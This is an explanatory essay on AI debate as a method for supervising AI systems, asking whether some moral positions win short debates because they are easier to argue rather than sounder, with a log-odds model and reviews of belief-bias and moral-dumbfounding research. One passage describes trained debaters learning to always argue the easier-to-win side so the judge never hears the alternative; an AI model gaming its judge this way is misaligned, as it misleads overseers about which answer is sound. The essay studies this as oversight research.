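# Unequal ease of arguing moral positions as a bias in AI debate

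## What does it mean for a moral position to be easy to argue?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily settle on their own. Two debaters, typically copies of one AI model, argue for competing answers. A judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The verdict is used as a training signal or as advice on which answer to trust. Most experiments have used questions with known answers so that the experimenters could check each verdict. Moral questions have no such answer key. A moral position might win a debate because the best reasons favour it, or because a debater can make it convincing in a few hundred words while the rival position needs a few thousand.

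### The debate proposal and its central claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the system can skip the debate and show users only the answer it would have opened with.

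Suppose two debaters disagree about where to go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues argue that the debaters don't need to list the beaches, prices or weather, because a strong debater picks the line of attack that the opponent is least able to answer, and that line is therefore evidence about all the others the debate could have taken. They draw an analogy from complexity theory, where a judge who can make only quick (polynomial-time) checks could, with ideal debaters, settle any question in PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class of questions is much larger than the class such a judge could settle alone.

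The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it treats as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Its one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A classifier acting as judge saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater, each having committed to a digit beforehand, took turns choosing the pixels. Every image had a label, so "honest" clearly meant arguing for the correct digit.

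Later research has mostly kept that feature. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) recount in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that newer protocols let the judge inspect only a small part of a much larger computation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weak judge reward a stronger model for correct answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the assumption behind the theoretical work, which is that some checking procedure can certify the correct answer when given a full sequence of arguments and replies. Nobody has such a procedure for moral questions. If the judge's own reaction were used instead, "correct" would mean no more than "wins", and the claim about lies would be empty.

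The researchers who proposed debate in 2018 acknowledged that someone might trust it to tell a cat from a dog but doubt it on complex moral questions. They also wondered whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that start out wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up essay from OpenAI, points out that researchers would train directly on an independent source of truth if they had one, and that without one they cannot tell whether a debate reached the right answer. The essay uses reflective equilibrium as a stand-in for the correct answer. This is roughly what a person would answer if they knew their own biases, had all the world's knowledge available and had unlimited time to think. The essay leaves open whether some actions are good in a further, objective sense.

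Lying in the ordinary sense requires a speaker to believe the claim is false, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Earlier experiments with an answer key instead equated lying with defending the wrong option. In a moral debate, both sides may believe everything they say. Holland and colleagues show that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Their formal result concerns hidden information that leaks through a transcript, not moral persuasion, but debaters have the same freedom in a moral debate, where the opponent has no falsehood to expose.

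### One sum, two uses

Two debaters might argue about how a charity should spend a fixed sum. Position A is that the charity should pay to treat one named sick child who lives nearby. Position B is that it should fund a programme that is expected to save more lives, but some years from now and among people nobody can yet name. Each debater gets 200 words to open.

The debater for A can start with the child, Hanna, who is six and lives four streets from the charity's office. Her doctors can cure her if somebody pays this month. If nobody pays, she will probably die, and the trustees will know whom they turned away. This opening needs one principle, that you rescue the person in front of you when you can, and most judges will already accept it. The debater can use one sentence to point out that the programme's figures are forecasts and may prove wrong, and still have about sixty words left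 for Hanna's parents.

The debater for B has to fit a longer argument into the same 200 words. The programme vaccinates infants, and on current estimates the sum would prevent about five deaths over ten years. For B to win, the judge has to accept that these estimates deserve trust, that a death in eight years is as bad as a death this month, and that people have no weaker a claim on help because nobody can name them. The judge also has to accept that five such claims together outweigh one, and that the charity owes its neighbours no special duty that would override the difference in numbers. A good debater can state each step in a sentence but cannot defend them all in 200 words, and the opponent will attack whichever looks weakest.

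The example shows only that A and B are not equally easy to argue in 200 words, not that B is right. Many people hold, on reflection, that closeness creates real duties, or that a near-certain rescue should come before a speculative one. Some philosophers reject any adding up of deaths across different people. The case against A is just as open.

### What can decide a verdict

A judge may pick one moral position over another because it is sounder or because it is easier to argue. A position's soundness is how well the best reasons support it, whatever a given judge thinks of them, though philosophers disagree about what that support consists of. Its ease of argument is how readily a competent debater can win a judge over to it in a given format, apart from its soundness. Ease depends on both the position and the format, so the same position might be hard to argue in 200 words but manageable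 in a two-hour seminar.

A's debater may also have been the better one. Carro and colleagues ran debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. In one of their two formats, the debaters swapped positions and argued again because, they wrote, some stances "may be intrinsically easier to defend". Without this side swap, a strong debater who happens to be assigned A can make A look easier to argue than it is.

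Speaking order also affects who wins. When the debaters spoke in turn, the AI judge in those experiments favoured whoever spoke second, but human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) favoured whoever spoke first. That study used questions with known answers. In debates where the experimenters had planted no bias, judges picked the true side 75% of the time when it spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. The sample was small (72), but a 43-point gap is unlikely to be noise.

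A moral position is also easier to argue when the judge believed it before the debate began. If the judge feels that one should help the child at the door, A's debater only has to remind them of this, while B's debater must first overcome that belief. Psychologists call the tendency to rate an argument by the believability of its conclusion belief bias, and Irving and colleagues listed it among their reasons to worry about debate. They noted that a debate follows a single path, which may run through premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

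Experiments with human readers indicate that how far an argument changes someone's mind depends partly on their starting position. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) recorded people's positions on contested issues, using a slider from −5 to 5, before and after they read an argument. Readers who began neutral moved further than those who began entrenched. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested factual claims about COVID-19, comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Debate improved accuracy by about 15% among judges with mainstream beliefs and about 5% among sceptics. The two groups' accuracy under consultancy did not differ reliably, so the contrast is suggestive at best, and it concerns facts rather than values.

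### The model in log-odds

Some positions may still win more than half the time after controlling for debater skill and speaking order. This surplus is the position advantage, and it is observable. Organisers of human debating tournaments already check for a rough version of it. *Standings Rules*, part of the manual for the widely used tournament program Tabbycat, describes a statistical test of whether affirmative and negative teams won a given motion equally often. One tournament's published *Motion Statistics* lists 17 wins for the proposition and 29 for the opposition on a motion to make foreign aid conditional on democratic improvement, and a 24 to 22 split on another motion. The program flagged the aid motion as unbalanced only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence. The raw count also includes the effects of any skill differences the draw did not even out and of speaking order, since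 the proposition normally speaks first.

Separating these influences takes a scale on which they add up, and win rates will not do, because they cannot go above 100%. Log-odds will. If a side wins with probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An even contest has log-odds of 0. A side that wins 80% of the time has odds of four to one, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39; its opponent, with 20%, sits at −1.39. The model for the charity debate is then:

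log-odds that A wins = (s_A − s_B) + o + v, where v = m + g

| Symbol | Name | Meaning in the charity debate |
|---|---|---|
| s_A − s_B | Skill difference | How much better A's debater is than B's, whatever the topic |
| o | Order effect | Positive when the speaking order helps A's debater |
| v | Position advantage | What is left for A between equal debaters with the order balanced |
| m | Soundness part | The lead A would have if judges responded only to the strength of the best reasons |
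| g | Ease gap | The rest of the position advantage |

The first line adds one term, v, to a standard statistical model. Chess ratings use skill differences in much the same way. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting AI models that compare pairs of responses, combines a difference in scores with an order term, in a form that dates to Davidson and Beaver in 1977. The added term v depends on the position, not on which debater holds it.

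Swapping sides separates a position's advantage from the debaters' skill. Suppose the order is balanced, and debater X wins 90% of the time when defending position A against debater Y. After the swap, Y defends A and wins 60% of the time. In log-odds, these win rates are 2.20 and 0.41. X's greater skill raised the first figure and lowered the second by the same amount, so their average, 1.30, is A's advantage. Half their difference, 0.90, is X's lead in skill. Between equally skilled debaters, A would win about 79% of the time.

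The same arithmetic can estimate the order effect in the human-judge study, with the true side as the position of interest. That side's 75% when speaking first and 32% when speaking second become log-odds of 1.10 and −0.75. This gives an order effect of about 0.93, several times the true side's advantage of 0.17.

The split of v into m and g, and therefore which position is sounder, cannot be inferred from a win rate alone. An advantage of 1.30 is equally consistent with A and B being equally sound and the whole advantage coming from ease, with A being much sounder and ease contributing nothing, or with B being sounder by 0.7 and A having an ease gap of 2.0.

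Prior belief has no separate term because it acts through v. A panel of paediatric nurses and a panel of health economists, for example, might give A quite different advantages. If part of a panel's prior belief reflects good reasons it has already taken in, that part belongs to m and the rest to g. But soundness is by definition the same for both panels, and the same at 200 words as at 2,000. So if changing only the judges or the word limit changes v, the change is in the ease gap. Researchers can therefore learn something about g even though they cannot observe it directly.

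### The thesis and what would count against it

The thesis to test is that verdicts in short moral debates follow the ease gap closely enough to mislead. They can favor the less sound position, which happens when g points against m and outweighs it. They can also exaggerate how much sounder one position is. If A and B are almost equally sound but A wins 80% of the time, the question looks settled when it is close.

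Training could make either error worse. In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers and try to win. If A wins 60% of debates between equally skilled debaters, a debater does best to argue A every time. Both debaters will then open with A, and the judge will never hear the case for B. The finished system, which no longer stages debates, will recommend treating the child. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives a related warning that a judge who welcomes statements reinforcing an ethical bias could produce debates more biased than the judge.

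Evidence that some moral positions are easier to argue would start with an advantage that persists when debaters swap sides and speaking order is balanced, and that is large compared with differences in debater skill. That would not be enough, because a sound position should have an advantage. Stronger evidence would be an advantage that changes with factors irrelevant to soundness. If position A's lead over position B shrinks when the word limit rises from 200 to 2,000, or when A's debater says "a child" instead of "Hanna", then part of the lead came from ease of argument. The name test is ambiguous, because some moral views hold that a relationship with an identified person changes what one owes, and on those views the name may be relevant to the argument's soundness.

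The thesis would be in doubt if position advantages in moral debates turned out to be small, or if they held steady across formats, word limits and panels of judges with very different starting beliefs. It would also be in doubt if judges who thought about the charity's choice for a week, with every argument in front of them, mostly reached the same verdict as they had after the 200-word debate. Debates on questions with known answers can also show how often a true but awkward answer loses to a false but intuitive one. They bear on moral debate only by analogy, because a judge who can check a quotation or a sum against the facts has help that the charity's trustees lack.

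## What makes a moral position easy or hard to defend in a short exchange?

In the charity debate, Hanna's debater has a familiar conclusion, a short argument and a vivid example, and sounds kind. Psychologists have studied these advantages separately, mostly by asking people to assess written arguments or dilemmas outside any debate. They have strong evidence that prior belief changes how people assess an argument, but their evidence that vivid detail persuades is weaker than most people would expect.

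### Agreement with prior belief

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ran the best-known experiments on belief bias. They gave students short prose passages and asked whether a conclusion followed if everything in the passage was true. In one passage, the premises were that no cigarettes are inexpensive and that some addictive things are inexpensive. It follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which most people already believe. In another, the terms were swapped, so that no addictive things were inexpensive and some cigarettes were. By the same logic, some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people do not believe. Two other versions had conclusions that did not follow, one believable and one unbelievable.

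The table gives the percentage of conclusions that the students accepted.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

A perfect reasoner would score 100 in both "valid" columns and 0 in both "invalid" ones. In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments for unbelievable ones. That gap shrank to 4 points in the second experiment and 14 in the third, but it never reversed. Validity mattered more when the conclusion was unbelievable, raising acceptance by 38 to 49 points. When the conclusion was believable, validity raised acceptance by at most 24 points, and in the first experiment it made no difference.

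Evans and colleagues tested several other explanations. In the second experiment, some students saw only the premises and others did not have to explain their answers, but all four groups showed the same pattern. In the third, students were told to answer yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed, and they still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments for believable conclusions. The students also did not divide neatly into logical and illogical people. Each student in that experiment saw two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other.

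Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for belief bias in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The first, selective scrutiny, is that people check an argument's logic only if they find its conclusion unbelievable. The second, misinterpreted necessity, is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so they go by belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. If selective scrutiny is right, a judge who likes one debater's conclusion will barely examine the argument for it, and the opposing debater must first give the judge a reason to look. If judges misunderstand the task, clearer instructions should help, though stricter wording in the paper's third experiment did little to improve judgments of invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

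Reasoning against one's beliefs also takes time. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 people were slower and less accurate when an argument's validity conflicted with the believability of its conclusion. A judge who reads a short debate quickly may skip this extra reasoning.

In the third experiment of Evans and colleagues, a believable conclusion raised the log-odds of accepting a valid argument by about 2.2 and an invalid one by about 3.5. Speaking order shifted the log-odds of winning by about 0.9 in the human-judged debates on questions with known answers. Accepting one argument is a different task from choosing between two, so these numbers only suggest that prior belief could easily matter more than who speaks first.

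Experiments with syllogisms are a limited guide to moral debates. The students were told to treat the passage as true and ignore everything else they knew, so any influence of belief counted as an error. Evans (2015) later accepted in *Uncertain deduction* that this kind of task maps poorly onto real-world reasoning. A judge in a moral debate has no such instructions and would often be wrong to follow them. If a series of plausible premises leads to the conclusion that torturing someone for fun is acceptable, a sensible judge decides that one of the premises must be false. The experiments do show that people find it hard to set their beliefs aside even when they are trying to.

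### The number of steps

The case for the vaccination programme had five steps. A's debater can add two more by claiming that another donor would pay for the vaccines anyway and that the charity's founders meant it to serve the town, which leaves B's debater with seven points to establish. Suppose the judge accepts each point with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones have passed. The whole case then passes with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so B loses more than half the time. If A's case has only one step, and the judge is equally likely to accept it, A's case passes 90% of the time.

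The calculation favors B because it assumes that all seven steps are equally exposed to attack. In a 200-word speech, B's debater has about 28 words for each step, while A's debater can spend an entire reply on the weakest one, because the whole case fails if any step fails. If that attack lowers the judge's probability of accepting one step from 0.9 to 0.5, the probability for the whole case falls to about 0.27. However, judges who accept one step of B's case may be more likely to accept the rest. The later probabilities would then be higher than 0.9, and the probability for the whole case would be higher than 0.48.

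B's debater can also offer a second argument. Two independent arguments, each with a 0.48 chance of passing, give the judge at least one good reason to choose B with probability 1 − 0.52², or about 0.73. This takes twice as many words, and the probability drops to about 0.70 if both arguments rely on the forecast that the programme will prevent five deaths. Adding more arguments that use the same forecast could never raise it above 0.9, because a judge who rejects the forecast rejects them all.

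Some of this discount is warranted. A seven-step argument has more places to go wrong than a one-step argument, so a judge should be less sure of its conclusion. If the right probability for each step is 0.98, the right probability for the whole chain is about 0.87, and only the further drop to 0.48 is bias. If the right probability for each step is 0.9, the chain's is about 0.48 and there is no bias.

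Small errors grow quickly along a chain. Undervaluing each step by 8 percentage points undervalues the whole argument by 39 points. If the judge picks B whenever the full chain passes, this shortfall alone would add about 2.0 in log-odds to the ease gap in A's favour. It is much harder to say what probability a moral step deserves. Epidemiologists can test a forecast of deaths prevented against later records, but no records could show whether a death in eight years is as bad as a death this month.

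The number of steps an argument needs also depends on the judge. A's argument looks short because the judge fills in most of it, including the premises that the treatment will work, that living nearby gives Hanna a stronger claim, and that the trustees may pass over people they will never meet. A judge who already agrees with A is unlikely to ask for a defence of any of these, especially if the selective scrutiny account is right. A panel of health economists might ask for all of them. Prior belief can therefore make one side's argument shorter than the other's, even when the two would be equally long if written out in full.

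The French economist Frédéric Bastiat complained about the same imbalance in *Economic Sophisms*, essays against tariffs that he began publishing in the 1840s. He wrote that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long and dry explanations to show that it was incomplete. A defender of a tariff can point to the factory it keeps open. A critic has to explain that customers pay more, that other businesses lose the money those customers would have spent there, and that exporters lose foreign buyers. But Bastiat was describing his own side's difficulty, and needing a long explanation is not evidence that a position is right. Elaborate false theories need long explanations too, and their opponents can sometimes tell that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. Some newer debate formats try to address this problem.

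### A single counterexample

A general moral principle is easy to attack because one exception is enough to cast doubt on it. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, describe an experiment by Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) in which participants tended to agree strongly that, when lives are at stake, one should always do whatever saves the most people. Their confidence in this principle fell after they read the Transplant case, in which someone kills one person and uses his organs to save five patients. The case takes one sentence to describe, but someone defending the principle has to explain either why the killing is acceptable or how to amend the principle without abandoning its main idea.

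The participants may not have made a mistake. Kumar and May treat the result as good news because it suggests that people revise their moral principles in response to arguments. Some philosophers would be less willing to give up the principle. Lerner (2013) discusses the view that certain moral propositions are self-evident, meaning that understanding them properly can be enough to justify believing them. Many philosophers who hold this view deny that judgments about particular cases can be self-evident. They can therefore keep a self-evident principle and reject a conflicting judgment about a case, even if nearly everyone shares that judgment. On their view, a debater who wins with one counterexample may have defeated the better-supported position.

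Counterexamples can also succeed when they miss the opponent's claim. A's debater might ask whether B would kill one healthy patient to save five. B's position does not imply that B should, since paying for vaccines kills nobody, and someone can believe that numbers matter without believing that they justify any means. But explaining the difference might take 40 of B's 200 words, and if B's debater ignores the question, the judge may think there is no answer.

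B's debater can use the same tactic. If A's debater relies on the principle that you rescue the person in front of you, B's debater can describe a lifeguard who is standing beside one drowning swimmer and has time to reach five others instead. So the advantage here goes to whichever debater has avoided stating a general principle, whether or not their position is the more intuitive one.

Debaters can also challenge a moral judgment by comparing it with a second case. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path. Most people favour acting in the first case and disapprove of it in the second, although acting saves five people and kills one in both. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay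 and colleagues, 2016) found that considering both versions together made people's judgments more consistent. Consistency alone doesn't favour either position, since people can become consistent by approving of the push or by disapproving of the diversion.

### Vivid detail

Hanna's name, age and street might hold a judge's attention better than an estimate of deaths prevented, and might be easier to remember when the judge decides. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed experiments comparing vivid and plain messages and found that most showed no clear difference in persuasion. Stories about individuals did tend to have more influence than statistics, but stories and statistics differ in more than vividness. Blondé and Girandola (2016) pooled the experimental evidence in *Revealing the Elusive Effects of Vividness* and found that vivid messages were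 more persuasive on average, although some individual studies had found the opposite.

Research on charitable giving is closer to Hanna's case. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported that people donated more after reading about one named child than after reading statistics about millions in need, which became a well-known example of the identifiable victim effect. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined the available studies in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* and found an average correlation of only about 0.05, which accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in people's responses. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the 2007 work with about a thousand participants and found no reliable difference.

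Plain arguments can raise donations too. Kumar and May describe experiments from several laboratories in which people read a philosophical argument for giving to effective charities and then chose how much of a possible bonus to donate. They pledged slightly more than people who had read nothing or something unrelated, especially when the argument was as engaging as a story. Kumar and May also cite a review of more than 500 studies of giving, which found that people are more likely to donate when they think their money will be effective, and effectiveness is the main argument for the vaccination programme.

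On this evidence, replacing "Hanna" with "a child" would probably change few verdicts. But the donation experiments mostly showed the two kinds of appeal to separate groups, while a debate judge reads both together and has to choose one. An effect too small to notice in donations could still matter in a close debate.

### What a position suggests about the speaker

People also judge the person who makes an argument. *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports five studies comparing how people see those who make judgments typical of deontology and those who judge by overall consequences. Deontology holds that some acts, such as killing, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Participants preferred people who made deontological judgments as social partners, rated them as more moral and more trustworthy, and trusted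 them more in economic games.

This preference makes sense in ordinary life, because someone who would not sacrifice you to benefit five strangers is in one respect a safer friend than someone who would. But the preference is not evidence that the sacrifice would be wrong. In the charity debate, B's debater has to argue for letting an identifiable child go untreated, and may seem cold as a result. The judge might then trust B's figures less, even though their accuracy doesn't depend on the debater's warmth.

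A judge who knows that debaters are assigned their sides has no reason to infer anything about a debater's character from the side it argues. When both debaters are copies of one AI model, the one that sounds cold would have argued for Hanna if assigned that side. Everett and colleagues did not study assigned debaters, so their results don't show how well judges would discount the impression of coldness. If judges fail to discount it, swapping sides will not remove the effect, because whichever debater argues for B will seem cold.

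### Intuitive positions that are hard to justify

Intuitive positions may be harder to defend than they have looked so far, because people sometimes hold on to a moral judgment without being able to give reasons for it. This is called moral dumbfounding. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reported the original study, in which an interviewer told stories to about 30 undergraduates. In the most famous story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

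The researchers also used a story about cannibalism and a dilemma about stealing to save a loved one's life. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers expected students to weigh reasons in the theft case, but to condemn the incest and the cannibalism without being able to explain why.

The interviewer played devil's advocate and answered objections with facts from the story. If a student mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer pointed out that Julie and Mark had used contraception. The share of students who said the pair's behaviour was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. The other 68% still condemned it, and many of them admitted that they could not say why. *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) used such results to argue that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and reason about them afterwards.

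The interview was like a debate in which each student was both debater and judge. The interviewer could point out in a few words that both siblings consented and nobody was hurt, and the students ran out of replies. Most of them still voted for their own side. A position can therefore be hard to support with stated reasons but easy to win with if the judge shares the intuition behind it.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that the students had lacked reasons. They suspected that people did not believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable its details were from 0 to 100. The detail that the siblings kept the secret scored 83, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer scored about 25, and the claim that nobody would experience bad consequences scored 20.

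Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in a similar way to the original study, and 21 condemned the siblings. After the interviewer told them to take it as given that no harm had occurred or would occur, none of the 21 changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from a list fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. Yet when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences. Most of those who had to explain the inconsistency said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or had thought the rules required them to assume there was no harm.

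In a third study, Royzman and colleagues estimated how many people were truly dumbfounded. They surveyed 53 students at intervals of several weeks and looked for those who accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and also thought that harmless acts cannot be wrong. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four withdrew the condemnation, one decided that harmless acts could be wrong, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students as truly dumbfounded.

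Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, proposed that participants might also have condemned the siblings for taking a risk that happened to turn out well, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Among 238 participants, those who thought harm had been more likely also judged the acts more wrong. The correlation was 0.64 for a milder version of the incest story, about cousins, and 0.42 for a story about eating human flesh. People could also produce this correlation by deciding that an act is wrong and then looking for harm. But participants condemned the acts more severely when Stanley and colleagues drew attention to harms that might have happened, which suggests that thinking about harm influences the judgment.

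Some dumbfounding remains after this scrutiny. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found it in 20% and 16% of participants in two later versions of the task, or 32% and 24% when bare declarations such as "it's just wrong" were also counted. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the method Royzman and colleagues used to screen out people with reasons had a false exclusion rate of 50%, compared with less than 10% for a later method. The true rate is probably well below 68% and well above one in 53, and it depends on what counts as having a reason.

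In interviews by Royzman and colleagues, ten students appealed to a moral rule, for example that incest is wrong in itself. An assurance that nobody was harmed does not answer that objection, yet seven of the ten went on to say that they had no strong reason for their view. A confident interviewer had led them to drop good replies that had never been refuted. In an AI debate, a judge reading a similar transcript would see a debater abandon one point after another and might conclude that the position had no support.

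Lack of practice may explain part of the difficulty. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues point out that people seldom discuss taboo acts, so they learn to classify them as wrong without rehearsing the reasons. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* that giving people something else to keep in mind can also make them less likely to offer reasons. An AI debater that has read a great deal of moral philosophy should suffer less from either problem. It could condemn an act by appealing to risk or family roles, which most students cannot do under questioning, so the condemning side would be easier to argue than the interviews suggest.

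### Intuitive, simple and vivid positions

Unlike in the charity debate, the intuitive position is often not the simple and vivid one. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A debater can state this in one sentence and apply it to almost any question. Yet it seems to recommend pushing someone off the footbridge to save five others, which most people think is wrong. Patil (2021) describes an influential theory that people reject such a sacrifice through an automatic emotional process, while approving of it takes deliberate effort. Many judges will therefore resist the utilitarian debater's conclusion, even though the principle behind it is easy to explain.

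Common-sense morality has nearly the opposite problem. Most people see a difference between diverting the trolley and pushing the person without needing an argument, but a rule that explains both reactions is hard to state. Kumar and May list several proposed rules, including prohibitions on battery and on using someone as a means, or a combination of these. *Moral Judgement & Rules* cites extensive evidence that ordinary moral intuitions also depend on whether the agent acted intentionally. A debater who tried to put all this into one principle would need several clauses and exceptions, and the opponent could look for a counterexample to each. The debater may do better to describe the two cases without stating a rule.

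Vividness depends even less on the position. The Transplant case is a vivid objection to utilitarianism, but a utilitarian can describe the five patients who will die waiting for organs. Similarly, B's debater can describe one infant with measles whom the vaccination programme would have protected. Although the infant does not exist yet, a few concrete sentences about her would remove some of A's advantage.

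Knowing that a position is intuitive is therefore not enough to predict which side the ease gap will favor. In a debate about Julie and Mark, a judge who goes by gut feeling will probably side with the debater who condemns them, while a judge told to consider only the reasons in the transcript may side with the debater who defends them. The same speeches could produce a positive ease gap with one panel and a negative one with another. If half of a panel judged in each way, the two sides might win equally often even though every judge was strongly biased.

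## Does ease of argument shape what people come to believe about morality?

If some moral positions are easier to argue than others, they should slowly gain supporters as the public argues about them over decades, and opinion polls should show it. Eriksson and Strimling (2015), in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen. Strimling and three colleagues tested the idea in 2019 on 44 years of American polling, and Souza (2020), in *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country*, explains their method before repeating the test in Brazil.

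This work is the best evidence so far that moral positions differ measurably in the arguments people can offer for them, and that the difference predicts which positions spread. It does not show that the positions that spread are less sound, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

### How the model works

The model divides moral arguments into those about harm, fairness and liberty, which concern what happens to individuals, and those about loyalty, authority and purity, which concern a group, its order or what it holds sacred. In large surveys, nearly everyone gives weight to the first kind. Conservatives give the second kind about as much weight, and liberals give it much less. The model simplifies this into two types of people, though real people fall along a continuum and liberals sometimes treat things as sacred too.

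Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues set out the mechanism in *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025). At each step, a person may hear an argument for someone else's opinion and, if the two disagree, may switch to it. A conservative switches with probability s in either direction. A liberal switches with probability s to the position that harm, fairness and liberty arguments support better, but switches away from it with probability only (1 − a)s, where a is the size of that position's argument advantage, between 0 and 1.

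Suppose 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives are each evenly split over same-sex marriage, and everyone hears one argument from a random person. Let s be 10% and a be 0.4. Of the 500 liberals who oppose same-sex marriage, about 250 hear a supporter, and 25 of them switch. Of the 500 liberals in favour, about 250 hear an opponent, but only 6% of them, or 15, switch. Support among liberals therefore rises by 10 people. Among conservatives, 25 people switch each way, so support stays the same. In the next round, conservatives are slightly more likely to hear a supporter than an opponent, so support starts to rise among them too.

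In general, let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured position, q the share of liberals in the population, and p = ql + (1 − q)c the position's overall support. If d is the chance of hearing an argument at each step, then:

change in l = ds[(1 − l)p − (1 − a)l(1 − p)]

change in c = dsq(l − c)

The first line subtracts the liberals who leave the position from those who join it. The second line shows that conservatives move only when liberal opinion differs from theirs. Change is faster when a or q is larger. But a affects only the speed, because once a position has some supporters, opinion stops changing only when everyone holds it, whether its advantage is 0.01 or 0.9.

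These equations do not represent whether an argument is sound. Eriksson and Strimling wrote in 2015 that the population drifts towards positions that suit the group with the narrower set of values. Liberals set the direction because some arguments do not persuade them, whether or not those arguments are sound.

### Measuring the argument advantage

Testing the model requires a measure of argument advantage that doesn't depend on the opinion trends it is meant to predict. The researchers asked survey participants a yes-or-no moral question, then gave them a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Participants ticked the arguments that supported their answer, then those they would expect from someone who had answered the other way.

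A position's argument advantage is the average share of participants who ticked the harm and fairness arguments for it, minus the same average for the opposite position. The score runs from −1 to 1. It differs from the position advantage in a debate, which is a surplus of wins.

Souza's survey on whether Brazil should adopt the death penalty provides a worked example. By then, researchers had added arguments about liberty and physical violence to the calculation, because earlier surveys suggested that both liberals and conservatives respond to them. The table gives the percentage of Brazilian participants who ticked each argument.

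| Argument | For the death penalty | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some people would be treated differently from others | 5.4 | 38.1 |
| Some people would act unfairly | 16.0 | 45.5 |
| Some people would be cruel | 23.4 | 28.5 |
| Some people's freedom of choice would be restricted | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Some people would be physically harmed or killed | 22.1 | 28.2 |
| Average | 14.1 | 30.1 |

The argument advantage of adopting the death penalty is 0.141 − 0.301, or −0.16, so the theory predicts that support for it will fall. More than three quarters of the gap comes from the two fairness arguments. The arguments about cruelty and violence favour neither side by much, perhaps because supporters can point to the murderer's victims.

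The score would mean little if participants simply ticked more arguments for their own side. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) tested for this bias in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, using 98 questions in the United States and 108 in the United Kingdom. They measured agreement between groups with a coefficient that equals 1 when the ratings are identical. It was 0.93 for American liberals and conservatives, close to the roughly 0.94 expected for two random halves of a single population.

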